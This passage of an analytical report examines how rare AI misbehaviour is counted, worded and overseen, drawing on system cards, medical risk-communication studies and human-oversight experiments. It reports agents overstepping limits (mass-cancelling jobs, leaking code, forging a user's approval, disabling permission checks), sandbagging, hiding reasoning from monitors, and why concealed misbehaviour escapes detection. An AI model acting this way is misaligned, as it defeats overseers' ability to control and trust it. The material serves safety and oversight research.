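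Those intervals account only for sampling error. The monitor relied on each model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out while working, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious cases but only 60% of Astra's, the true reduction would be 30%, not 53%. The difference would disappear only if the monitor were less than half as likely to catch Astra's cases as Sol's.

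The rates also depend on where the monitor draws the line between levels. It gave Astra a level 1 or 2 flag on 13.62% of tasks, or nearly 7,400. If one in a hundred of those belonged at level 3, Astra's count would be about 108 instead of 34. Sol's count would also rise, since it had even more low-level flags, so the comparison between the two would be less affected than either rate.

Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Such awareness may make a model behave better than usual, but Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags when OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed it. This exclusion would miss any tasks in which a model was aware of a possible test but its reasoning didn't show it.

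The same system card shows that results from adversarial tests can differ widely from these rates. On the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark, where OpenAI had planted a forbidden shortcut, Sol tried to use the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. In a test of whether the models respected warnings at work, Sol tried to get around them 64% of the time and Astra 19%. These tests measure different behaviors from the Codex simulation, so the gap does not imply an error in either. Someone who read only the difficult tests would expect far more misbehavior in daily work than the simulation found, and a larger improvement from one model to the next. OpenAI warns that the simulation describes internal use better than use by customers.

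### A day of testing before internal use

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners in April 2026, describes a 24-hour testing window to catch dangerous behavior before staff could widely use the first version as an agent on internal systems. A team ran about a dozen kinds of test, including attacks by security specialists and a replay of a week of real prompts from internal coding work. The team found no sign of coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead.

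The most worrying behaviors appeared only afterwards, in monitored use by staff. An early version was asked to stop one evaluation job and shut down every similar job anyone at the company was running. Another time, it posted internal code on a public web page. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving versions before the final one.

Rarity explains part of the failure. Anthropic's monitoring later found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's completions, and clearly dishonest behavior in fewer than 0.0002%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, testers would need to examine about 30,000 completions at the higher rate and 1.5 million at the lower, even if their monitor caught every case. Both rates are upper limits, so the number of completions needed would be larger.

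Even a larger replay might not have been enough. Anthropic reports that it had trouble imitating, in automated tests, the long sessions on networked computers where the worst behavior occurred, and that testers concentrated on blatant failures because of the deadline. The small group with early access could not try as wide a variety of tasks as the whole company later did. Staff also gave the new model more freedom than earlier ones because it was more capable and usually more reliable. A week of prompts written for an older model could not include the work that people handed over only once they trusted the new one.

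## How readers interpret words such as rare

Replacing an accurate rate with a word can mislead people. Someone who reads that a model "rarely" deletes files without permission has to guess whether that means one task in fifty or one in a million. The best evidence on these guesses comes from medicine leaflets rather than AI. European guidelines give words such as "rare" exact meanings, which researchers can compare with what patients believe.

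### What patients infer

In drug leaflets for patients, a "common" side effect affects between 1% and 10% of patients, a "rare" one between 0.01% and 0.1%, and a "very rare" one below 0.01%. *Provision of information about drug side-effects to patients* (2002) reports four studies in which more than 750 people estimated the probability of a side effect from words or from numbers. The words led to "gross overestimation of risk", and the researchers wanted them kept out of leaflets until someone had found out how patients interpret them.

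A randomized trial then tested two of the words on 120 people at cardiac rehabilitation clinics in Leeds, all taking a statin after heart surgery or a heart attack. Each person read about one possible side effect, either constipation or pancreatitis, a dangerous inflammation of the pancreas. Half of those who read about each side effect saw its frequency as a word, and the other half saw it as a percentage.

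| Side effect | Stated frequency | Average estimate from the word | Average estimate from the percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constipation | "Common" or 2.5% | 34.2% | 8.1% |
| Pancreatitis | "Rare" or 0.04% | 18% | 2.1% |

Patients who read "rare" gave an average estimate 450 times the true rate. Patients who read words such as this also had a worse opinion of the medicine than those who read percentages. The researchers warn that such words may lead people to make inappropriate decisions about taking it.

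Patients gave an average of 2.1% even though they had just read "0.04%". Some may have thought that their own risk was higher than other people's. But each group had only about 30 patients, so a single answer of 50% would raise the average by 1.7 points, and most of the others could have answered correctly. A few very high answers can't explain the 18% average as easily, because about eleven of the 30 patients would have had to answer 50%.

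Medical training helps only somewhat. Berry, Holden and Bersellini (2004), in *Interpretation of recommended risk terms*, found that doctors also overestimated the risk of side effects when they read the European words. With a different set of six labels, doctors again overestimated the risk, but by less than lay people did. Engineers who read a safety report may likewise guess closer than the public but still too high, though none of these studies involved software.

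The results of a later survey seem to show the opposite. In *How does the side-effect information in patient information leaflets influence … expectations?*, Webster, Weinman and Rubin (2017) asked 1,003 adults in England to imagine taking a new drug. Half were told it could cause dizziness, and the other half were told it could cause kidney failure. Few people expected a "rare" side effect to happen to them.

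| Word | Share of patients affected | People who thought it likely or very likely to happen to them |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | Over 10% | 51.9% |
| Common | 1% to 10% | 45.0% |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to 1% | 8.1% |
| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 5.8% |
| Very rare | Below 0.01% | 4.1% |

The survey measured personal expectation on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Someone who believes a side effect has an 18% chance of happening would still call it unlikely, so the survey and trial results can both be correct. The survey also showed people a number beside each word, as current European guidelines recommend. When Webster and colleagues separately asked how many patients in 10,000 would have a side effect described only by a word, the answers were largely unrelated to what people expected for themselves.

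The table also suggests that people barely distinguish between the words at the bottom of the scale. The share of people expecting the side effect fell sharply from "common" to "uncommon" but only halved from "uncommon" to "very rare", even though the true frequency falls at least tenfold, and usually far more. Some people may have moved from "unlikely" to "very unlikely", which these percentages would not show. Still, a safety team's choice between "rare" and "very rare" may not change what most readers take away.

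Printing a word such as "rare" together with a number does not necessarily help readers. Webster and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who saw both gave higher estimates than people who saw only the number.

### From a count to a word

When a form asks whether a model fails "rarely", "sometimes" or "often", raters have to turn their impression of the frequency into one of those words. Log-odds compression may already have inflated that impression, and two raters who remember the same count may still choose different words.

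Range-frequency theory, which dates from 1965, explains how this can happen. It holds that people judge a quantity against other quantities they have in mind. They consider how far it lies between the lowest and the highest, and also where it ranks among all of them, and their rating is a compromise between the two. On a scale from 0 to 1,

rating = w × (x − lowest)/(highest − lowest) + (1 − w) × (rank − 1)/(N − 1)

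Here x is the frequency in question, N is the number of frequencies the person has in mind, rank counts up from the lowest, and w is the weight on the first comparison.

Suppose two testers each find that a model invents a source in 1% of responses. The first has spent the month on failures that occur at rates of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and 1.5%. The second has been testing a weaker product, whose failures occur at rates of 0.5%, 5%, 10% and 20%. In this example, w is 0.5, and five words, from "very rarely" to "very often", each cover a fifth of the scale.

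| | Position between lowest and highest | Position by rank | Rating | Word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.70 | Often |
| Second tester | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.14 | Very rarely |

Both testers counted correctly. A manager who saw only their words would think that they had tested different models.

More seriously, the formula implies that ratings can fail to show a model's improvement. If every failure became ten times rarer, and testers compared the failures only with one another, they would give each failure the same rating as before, including those they had rated "often".

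*Never … Often?* (Strueder, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that fits the theory. Students reported how often they went to the movies. Some believed the researchers were interested in city residents, while others believed they were interested in fellow students, who go more often. This belief changed the students' ratings on a verbal scale but not the number of visits they reported.

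In their first study, Strueder and colleagues asked 455 students about eight habits, such as flossing and eating red meat. The students rated how often they did each one on a seven-point scale with words at the ends, and also gave the frequency as a number. They then compared themselves with close peers, the average person of their age and gender, expert recommendations and their own past. These comparisons helped predict the ratings even after the researchers allowed for the numbers, and comparisons with expert recommendations and the average person were especially influential. A second study found the same pattern and suggested that people rely on a loose impression, such as "more than most", instead of comparing figures.

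These studies show an association, but the direction of cause is uncertain. The students gave their ratings before making the comparisons, so someone who had just claimed to floss very frequently might then have claimed to floss more than other people. The researchers tried to remove such answering habits by including a comparison with the average European, which should have meant little to American students, but this may have removed only part of the effect. The movie experiment is better evidence about cause because the researchers controlled the comparison.

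Raters of AI outputs can judge frequency against different standards, including the previous version of the model, a competitor's model and the company's policy. One rater might write "rarely" because the previous version made threats more often, while another might write "often" because they believe a model should never threaten anyone. The meaning of these words also depends on the type of behavior. Strueder and colleagues point out that "often" can mean a few earthquakes a year to a Californian but a great many gunshots in a western.

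### Rarity in system cards

Developers sometimes define these words. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September 2026, Anthropic uses "rare" for behavior that its monitoring found in less than 0.01% of completions (single outputs from the model), and "very rare" for less than 0.001%. On the European scale, everything below 0.01% is "very rare", so a reader who learned the words from medicine leaflets would expect Anthropic's "rare" behaviors to be more common than they are.

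The meanings of these words also vary between documents. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic described "occasional" attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions and "rarer" attempts to get into a service illegitimately, but gave a single limit of 0.01% for both together. The summary of the Fable 5.1 card likewise gives a single limit of 0.01% for its "rare" and "very rare" cases, without showing the tenfold difference between them. Other uses have no number. In the summary of the Claude Opus 5.5 card, for example, Anthropic writes only that the model "rarely" refused harmless requests.

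An upper limit such as "less than 0.01%" is much more informative than a word such as "rare", but readers also need the total to work out how many cases there could be. Less than 0.01% of a million completions is fewer than 100 cases, while less than 0.01% of a billion could be almost 100,000. Anthropic does not give the total or the number of cases alongside its limits. The monitored completions also came from both real work and tests, and a reader who wants to know what will happen in real work needs separate figures for each.

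An agent may produce hundreds of completions in one task. If each task had 200 completions, a behavior found in 0.01% of completions could affect up to one task in fifty, and few people would call that rare.

The limits describe what an automated monitor found. If the monitor catches only a tenth of cases, the true rate could be as high as 0.1%. The card doesn't give the monitor's detection rate. It refers readers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for details of the monitor, including a section on evaluations of it.

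The count of a rare behavior can depend on whether anyone looks for it, as an incident in the same card shows. A company testing Fable 5.1 found that in one of thousands of trials the model had used a flaw in the test setup to read files it was not supposed to reach. Before then, the company would presumably have counted no such cases for the previous model, Fable 5, but a search of its older results showed that Fable 5 had done the same thing in the same test.

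Words such as "rare" also don't indicate how severe a behavior is. In one "rare" case, Fable 5.1 got past a check that required the user's approval for a deletion by supplying a quotation the user had never written. The "very rare" cases include plans to launch other agents with their permission checks switched off, as well as minor mistakes such as a wrong ending on a web address. Readers can tell serious cases from minor ones using Anthropic's descriptions of individual cases, but not from "very rare" or the 0.001% figure alone.

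The limits are also too loose for comparing models. Anthropic judges that Fable 5.1 gets around restrictions at a rate "probably below that of Claude Mythos 5", and it had earlier called Opus 5's rate comparable to Mythos 5's. Both Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 have a limit of 0.01%, so the published figures would be the same whether one model got around restrictions half as often as the other or ten times as often.

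Elsewhere in the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic gives figures that readers can check and explains what the testers counted. Testers tried to hijack the model while it operated a computer, making 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. Two of the 2,800 attempts (0.07%) succeeded, compared with five against Opus 5. These counts give 95% confidence intervals of 0.02% to 0.26% for Fable 5.1 and 0.08% to 0.42% for Opus 5. The intervals overlap, which supports Anthropic's statement that the difference could be noise. The true uncertainty is greater, because attempts within a scenario are alike, and all five successes against Opus 5 came from a single scenario. These are attack success rates, not rates in ordinary use.

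Even a precise percentage is unclear unless readers know what it counts. In the November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that 43% of transcripts from one set of tests scored at least 6 out of 10 for awareness of being tested. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the wording leaves the prevalence of this awareness unclear. A score of 6 means the awareness was connected to something the model chose to do, while a score between 2 and 5 can mean the model was aware of the test but did nothing about it. The share of transcripts with any awareness could therefore be well above 43%.

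### Rewriting a vague sentence

Suppose a developer's report contains the sentence "In rare cases, the agent deleted files without permission." Readers cannot tell how many times this happened, how many tasks the agent performed, how anyone found out or whether the files mattered.

The invented version below omits "rare" because the word can raise readers' estimates even when a number accompanies it. Its confidence interval covers only chance variation in the confirmed cases. The correction for missed cases is rougher, because deletions that testers plant may be easier to catch than real ones.

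> In October, staff gave the agent 200,000 tasks. An automated monitor read the full log of every task and flagged 61. Two reviewers confirmed that the agent had deleted files without permission in 18 of these, or 0.009% of all tasks (95% confidence interval: 0.006% to 0.014%). The monitor had caught 40 of 50 deletions that testers planted, so the true rate is probably nearer 0.011%. In 16 of the 18 cases the agent deleted only temporary files, but in the other two it destroyed work that staff could not recover.

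## Human oversight of systems that seldom fail

People who supervise an AI system have to decide how closely to check it, and they have reason to check less when it seems reliable. This could create a feedback loop in which they see few failures, conclude that failures are rare, check less, and so see even fewer.

Suppose an agent completes 200 tasks a week and gets 4 wrong. A supervisor who spends ten minutes on each task catches half of the errors, or 2 a week. If the supervisor starts spending five minutes per task and catches only a quarter of the errors, the number found falls to 1 a week. The agent still gets 4 tasks wrong, but it seems to have improved. Dividing the errors found by the tasks checked would not reveal the problem, because the supervisor still checks all 200 tasks, only less carefully.

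Checking less is sensible when failures really are rare and easy to fix. The danger is that failures seem rare partly because the supervisor is not checking carefully. The evidence is strongest that weaker checking finds fewer failures, and weakest for the full loop, in which finding fewer failures also leads supervisors to check less.

### Programmers supervising an agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. Participants could read, edit and run the agent's code, which had to pass automated checks before they handed it in. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect that passed the checks in two others, and had a defect that made the checks fail in the remaining two, with a comment explaining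 the problem.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results (39%). In 34 of the other 43 tasks, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high when they left the defect in as when they fixed it.

Few of them had simply trusted the agent. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they made at least one check beyond the required ones.

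| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognizing it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, the agent wrote billing code that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a cancelled charge would have looked thorough but missed the defect. Charging and refunding the same amount would have exposed it, because the balance should have been zero.

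Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This is consistent with lighter checking finding fewer defects, although some of the extra time must have gone into repairs. The share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the overall rate of 39% depends as much on which defects the researchers chose as on the participants.

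The agent failed in four of every six tasks, so the experiment can't show that people are more likely to miss errors when they are rare. It does show that asking supervisors whether they checked, or how confident they are, would reveal little about how many errors they missed.

People can also intervene often without correcting the worst errors. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) had 184 people predict how American high-school students had ranked on a math test. Participants started each prediction from a recommendation by a statistical model or another person, which they could change. They changed 64% of the recommendations with small errors and 60% of those with large errors (the worst quarter, off by at least 26 percentile points). Their changes averaged 11.3 points when the error was small and 9.6 when it was large.

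The monitors' final predictions were off by an average of 18.0 points, slightly worse than the 17.4 for another group who had to accept the recommendations unchanged. The monitors had the same facts about each student as the model did, and nobody told them how accurate their answers were. A student whose score did not fit the profile would probably have misled both the monitors and the model. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for human oversight in which catching errors depends on how detectable they are and on the overseer's ability and power to intervene. The monitors had the power to intervene but little chance of telling which recommendations needed changing.

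### When suggestions become more accurate

A more direct test of the loop is to vary how often a system fails and see whether people catch a smaller share of its failures when failures are rarer. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) did this with a search task. Participants looked for a T among ten similar letters on a cloudy background. A blue box marked the letter that a machine-learning model had supposedly identified as the T, though the researchers placed the boxes themselves. They told participants the boxes might be wrong and gave no feedback.

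In the main experiment, 208 people worked with models whose boxes were right between 50% and 95% of the time. One type of error was a false alarm, in which the model drew a box around the wrong letter in an image with no T. People only had to look inside the box to catch it, and those with inaccurate models almost always did. People whose model was 95% accurate caught significantly fewer of these errors than people whose model was 50% accurate.

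Participants had more trouble when the model failed to mark a T. At every accuracy level, they found fewer than 70% of the unmarked Ts, while people working without boxes found about 74% of all Ts. The boxes seem to have discouraged people from searching the rest of the image.

Later experiments did not consistently replicate the effect of accuracy. The table shows the share of errors people caught when the model was 70% accurate and when it was 90% accurate.

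| Experiment | Wrong boxes caught, 70% model | Wrong boxes caught, 90% model | Unmarked Ts caught, 70% model | Unmarked Ts caught, 90% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 94% | 89% | 66% | 52% |
| Wrong boxes only | 78% | 64% | | |
| Unmarked Ts only | | | 48% | 37% |
| One third wrong boxes, two thirds unmarked Ts | 69% | 50% | 46% | 26% |
| Half of each | 66% | 62% | 41% | 36% |
| Two thirds wrong boxes, one third unmarked Ts | 58% | 89% | 44% | 44% |
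| Plain reminder to be accurate | 41% | 55% | 28% | 30% |
| Warning to look out for model errors | 49% | 63% | 35% | 41% |

People caught a smaller share of the more accurate model's errors in most of the first five rows, but not in the last three. Only the main experiment required workers to have a strong record on the recruitment site, and workers in the other experiments were more likely to accept a box without looking at it. The averages can also hide a split between participants. When every error was a wrong box, five of about 30 participants accepted all or nearly all of the 70% model's wrong boxes, compared with eleven of about 30 for the 90% model. Greater accuracy may therefore cause some people to stop checking and have little effect on the rest.

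People caught a smaller share of the more accurate model's errors, but fewer errors got through in total. In the main experiment, the 70% model left 12 Ts unmarked and people overlooked about 4 of them. The 90% model left 4 unmarked and people overlooked about 2. The less careful checking also made the improvement look slightly larger than it was, because the number of unmarked Ts fell by 67% while the number that people caught fell by 74%.

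### Whether belief explains the checking

In the proposed loop, people check less because they have concluded that failures are rare. At the end of their main experiment, Matzen and colleagues asked participants to estimate the model's accuracy. Of the 208 participants, 68 chose the right figure, 42 chose one that was too high and 98 chose one that was too low. Seeing a mostly correct model did not usually lead people to overestimate its accuracy.

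Among people using the 50% model, those who overestimated its accuracy responded correctly to 67% of the images it got wrong, compared with 85% for those who estimated its accuracy correctly and 78.5% for those who underestimated it. This comparison was exploratory, and the condition had about 35 people. Overestimating the model's accuracy may have made people check less carefully, but missing its errors could also have led them to overestimate it, since someone who overlooks half of a model's errors has good reason to think it accurate.

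*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) provides evidence against a simple link from belief to checking. Participants classified pictures of invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI system suggested a label for each of 60 samples and was wrong on 10 (16.7%). One group read beforehand that 20% of the suggestions were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy.

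| What participants read | Wrong suggestions followed | Estimated AI error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% are wrong | 13% | 27.3% |
| 80% are correct | 20% | 35.0% |
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 22.3% |

The third group gave the most accurate estimate and followed the most wrong suggestions. If checking depended only on the believed error rate, the second group should have been the most careful. The third group's estimate may have been accurate partly by accident, since people who accept a wrong suggestion probably don't count it as an error. It is therefore unproven that people check less because they believe failures are rare, even if some describe themselves that way. One regular AI user, describing their reaction to seeing the system do a good job, told Dissanayake and colleagues in an interview, "I can offload this. Let it do it."

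No study in this group followed supervisors long enough to observe the whole loop. The closest evidence comes from the order of the programming tasks. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the previous task had contained a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Across all tasks, participants caught about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure as after one.

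If a single success can undo the effect of a visible failure, a supervisor of a system that fails once in a thousand tasks would almost never be at their most alert. This would fit the finding that people who learn about a rare event from experience often act as if it will not happen. But the supervisor would have far more practice than these participants had, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

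### "We would have noticed"

The same problem affects a common argument about AI models used at work. Staff use the model constantly and nobody has noticed a certain behavior, so it must be rare. The argument depends on this equation:

expected sightings = uses × rate × chance of noticing

Suppose a company's staff give a model a million tasks in a month, and it misbehaves in 0.01% of them, or 100. If sightings are independent, the chance that staff see no misbehavior is e raised to minus the expected number of sightings. By the rule of three, staff who see no misbehavior in a month can rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/(number of tasks × chance of noticing each case).

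| Type of misbehavior | Chance of noticing a case | Expected sightings | Chance of no sightings | Highest rate consistent with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious, such as a deleted project | 50% | 50 | Almost zero | 0.0006% |
| Plausible-looking, such as a subtle bug | 5% | 5 | 0.7% | 0.006% |
| Deliberately concealed | 0.1% | 0.1 | 90% | 0.3% |

(The chances of noticing are invented.)

The argument from a lack of sightings is very strong for obvious misbehavior but nearly worthless for concealed misbehavior, which could happen 3,000 times a month without anyone seeing it. Someone might think there is a 10% chance that the model misbehaves 3,000 times a month and a 90% chance that it never does. After a month without sightings, they should lower the 10% to less than 0.1% if the misbehavior is the plausible-looking kind, but only to about 9% if it is concealed.

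Catching misbehavior also takes several steps. Someone has to read the output, see that it is wrong, suspect misbehavior instead of an ordinary mistake, and report it. If each step happens half the time, the overall chance is about 6%. A programmer who finds a bug that a model inserted on purpose could easily take it for an ordinary mistake, and will probably just fix it. The chance is lower still if the model misbehaves mainly where nobody is likely to look.

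As staff come to trust a model, they use it more and check it less. This feedback loop makes the argument from a clean record misleading over time. If use doubles and the chance of noticing a failure halves, the expected number of noticed failures stays the same, although "two million tasks without a problem" sounds twice as reassuring as one million.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, relies partly on this kind of argument. Anthropic reasons that if its earlier models had consistently pursued harmful goals, it would have seen warning signs after release. It also considers whether Mythos Preview might sandbag, or deliberately do poor work, on safety research. Anthropic thinks frequent, severe sandbagging would very likely come to light informally during internal use, because researchers pay close attention to the quality of the model's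 work.

Anthropic also cites automated monitoring, reviews of training data, and tests of how well the model can hide what it is doing. It gives its experience with earlier models less weight than before, because Mythos Preview was a larger advance than previous releases. It concedes that a model could act only in ways that stay unnoticed for months, though it finds this very unlikely for its earlier models. It also concedes that rare, mild sandbagging could escape notice.

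Anthropic thinks such rare sandbagging would add little to the most serious risks. That is reasonable when the harm comes from a large amount of slightly poor work, since more of it does more harm but is also more likely to be noticed. The argument would not cover a few well-chosen acts of sabotage, which Anthropic assesses separately. Staff also do not yet trust the model enough to skip reviewing its work, which Anthropic counts as a safeguard but expects to weaken as models become more reliable.

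In April, Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low. In its later system card for Claude Fable 5.1, it raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Planting failures

A team can measure how likely its supervisors are to notice a failure by planting failures and counting how many they catch. Airport security services do this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. A team overseeing an AI agent might put known defects into code the agent wrote and remove them before anyone uses it. If supervisors catch 10 of 50 planted defects, their chance of noticing one is about 20%, so there are probably about five real defects for every one they find.

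Estimating a catch rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 96 planted cases. Anthropic added five transcripts from a red-teaming exercise to a day of internal traffic, and the later stage of its monitoring system, which selects what researchers see, selected four of them. With only five cases, that stage's true catch rate could be anywhere from 28% to over 99%.

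The planted cases also have to resemble the failures that matter. In another exercise, Anthropic trained a model to put bugs into code only after several uses with the same memory file. The company's pre-release audit missed the problem, but its monitoring caught it. Audits had caught the misbehaving models in all its earlier exercises of this kind, so a team that had stopped after those would have been too confident in its audits.

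It is less clear that planting failures makes people better at catching real ones, since planted targets in visual search mainly helped people find targets of the same kind. Feedback on missed errors may help more. After the first three programming tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Participants made extra checks as often as before, but chose better what to check. Some of this improvement could have come from practice, since every participant received the feedback.

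Planting cases can also increase false alarms, because it makes cases seem more common. Consider the ideal rater from the earlier example, with a d′ of 3, who reads 1,000 outputs that include 10 real cases. Planting 100 more cases raises the prevalence from 1% to 10%. If the rater adjusts, they would catch about 8 of the 10 real cases instead of 5, but would wrongly flag about 13 harmless outputs instead of 1. That may be worthwhile if someone can review the flags.

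### Warnings and selected outputs

Warnings take little effort and had a clear effect in some experiments. In a second experiment by Vicente and Matute, people who read that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes followed about 17% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 30% for those who did not. The warning did not appear to make people reject good advice, since both groups made errors about 6% of the time on equally difficult samples where the AI was right. But in a third experiment, people who had the warning and the AI's suggestions still made more errors than people who worked without AI.

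These warnings were about an AI system that got one in six suggestions wrong, always on the same kind of sample. An accurate warning about a system that fails once in a thousand tasks would be much less alarming, and might even reassure people.

Matzen and colleagues also tested warnings. Averaged over the three accuracy levels, people told to watch for any kind of model error caught 59% of wrong boxes and 37% of unmarked Ts, while those only reminded to be accurate caught 43% and 26%. Warnings about one type of error did no better than the general warning, even for that type. People told to watch for unmarked Ts caught 31% of them.

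Directing attention to images without a T helped participants catch more of the unmarked Ts. When the researchers said that identifying these images correctly mattered most, participants spent longer on them and caught about 42% of the unmarked Ts. Their overall accuracy was about the same as that of people who got the plain reminder. Directing people to images with a T did not produce a similar gain.

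A monitor that selects outputs for human review works somewhat like the blue boxes, and people may likewise neglect whatever it leaves unmarked. Catching more can also mean more flags to review. When Anthropic let one of its automated monitors reason before giving a verdict, detection rose from 70% to 93% on a test in which Mythos Preview had successfully carried out a hidden task. The share of ordinary internal traffic that the monitor flagged rose from 0.3% to 1%, though the traffic itself may also have changed. In 100,000 transcripts, that would be 1,000 flags instead of 300, most of them presumably false.

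Researchers at Anthropic review only about 50 cases a week, so a later stage of the system discards 95% of this monitor's flags before anyone sees them. Monitoring flagged two incidents in which Mythos Preview had mistakenly deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the system did not pass them on to researchers. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the later stage concentrates on more dangerous behavior.

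## Rare behaviors in preference data

People who supervise an agent are at least looking for failures, while developers ask the people who supply preference data which of two responses they prefer. Nobody in this process states how often a model misbehaves, but the raters' choices still affect how often the next model will.

Developers usually use the choices to train a reward model, which gives each response a score. In the common Bradley-Terry version, the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

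chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

When two responses have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring either one, and when one leads by 1.1, the rater has a 75% chance of preferring it. Training adjusts the scores to fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. Developers then train the language model to write responses that score highly, while limiting how far it moves from its earlier behavior. Many developers now also train on synthetic data based on written principles.

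A fault's frequency affects this process only by changing how often the fault appears in a pair and how often the rater notices it.

### What a rare fault does to the totals

Suppose two models are equally good, except that one shows a fault in a share p of its responses. Raters compare one response from each model. They notice the fault with probability s and then always choose the other response. In every other comparison, they are equally likely to choose either. The model without the fault therefore wins this share of comparisons:

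ps + (1 − ps)/2 = 1/2 + ps/2

If p is 0.1%, as in the running example, and raters notice half of the cases, the better model wins 50.025% of the time.

Chance moves the winning share by about 0.5/√n in n comparisons. The difference must be about 2.8 times that large for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. Solving for n gives about 7.85/(ps)², or 31 million comparisons in this example.

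| Rate of the fault | Comparisons needed if raters notice every case | If they notice half | If they notice a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 780 | 3,100 | 78,000 |
| 1% | 78,000 | 310,000 | 7.8 million |
| 0.1% | 7.8 million | 31 million | 780 million |

Detecting a fault takes a hundred times as many comparisons if the fault is ten times rarer, and the same is true if raters notice it a tenth as often. The two problems tend to occur together, because people miss a larger share of cases when cases are rare.

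Most of the 31 million comparisons do not help detect the fault, because it appears in only about 31,000 of them. The faulty response would lose 75% of the pairs that contain the fault, so if someone could pick out those pairs, about 30 would be enough to detect the difference. A dataset of 30,000 comparisons would contain that many.

A reward model takes the responses as input, so it can sometimes pick out rare behaviors. It could learn to score threats lower from a modest number of examples, because a threat is visible in the text. An invented source that looks genuine is harder to detect. If the reward model cannot distinguish it from a real one, the raters' rejections will look random. *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (2025) argues that the parts of a reward model that handle rare situations get little training, which makes the model's scores in those situations overconfident and inconsistent.

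### Missed faults and liked faults

More data will not help if raters never notice a fault, and can make the fault worse if they like it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze an idealized version of training that shows the difference between these two cases. Training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(β × score), where β measures how strongly training favors high scores, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

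The table applies this to a fault that starts at a frequency of 0.1%, assuming that the reward model has learned exactly how often raters choose the faulty response and that responses otherwise score the same.

| How raters treat the fault | How often they choose the faulty response | Rate after weak training (β = 1) | Rate after strong training (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice half the cases and reject them | 25% | 0.03% | 0.0004% |
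| Never notice it | 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Mildly like it | 60% | 0.15% | 0.75% |

Training makes a fault more common if raters like it and leaves its rate unchanged if they miss it. The calculation here assumes unlimited data, so the fault's starting rate doesn't affect its score. With real data, rarity makes the score less reliable, but collecting more comparisons would only make the score more reliably favorable for the fault in the last row, which raters like.

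Among the faults that people like in a model, the best studied is sycophancy, in which the model flatters users or agrees with them when it should not. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Some participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where most people would think they were in the wrong, and others discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Participants rated the quality of replies that took their side 9% to 15% higher than that of replies that did not, although the agreeable replies made them less willing to apologize or make amends. The experiments had no neutral replies, so some of the gap may reflect a dislike of criticism.

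Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models had learned this preference. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. For roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. When they picked the highest-scoring of several responses, the model agreed with users more often on those questions and less often on the others.

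But human preferences are probably not the main source of sycophancy in every model. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models. Before preference training, when the models had only learned to imitate example responses, their scores were already at least 92% of their scores afterwards. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. These mixed results are compatible with those of Shapira and colleagues, whose reward models favored correction on most questions. But the tests are designed to provoke sycophancy, and the trained models scored between 43% and 94%, so the results can't show how preference training affects rare behaviors.

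### Approval of rare conversations

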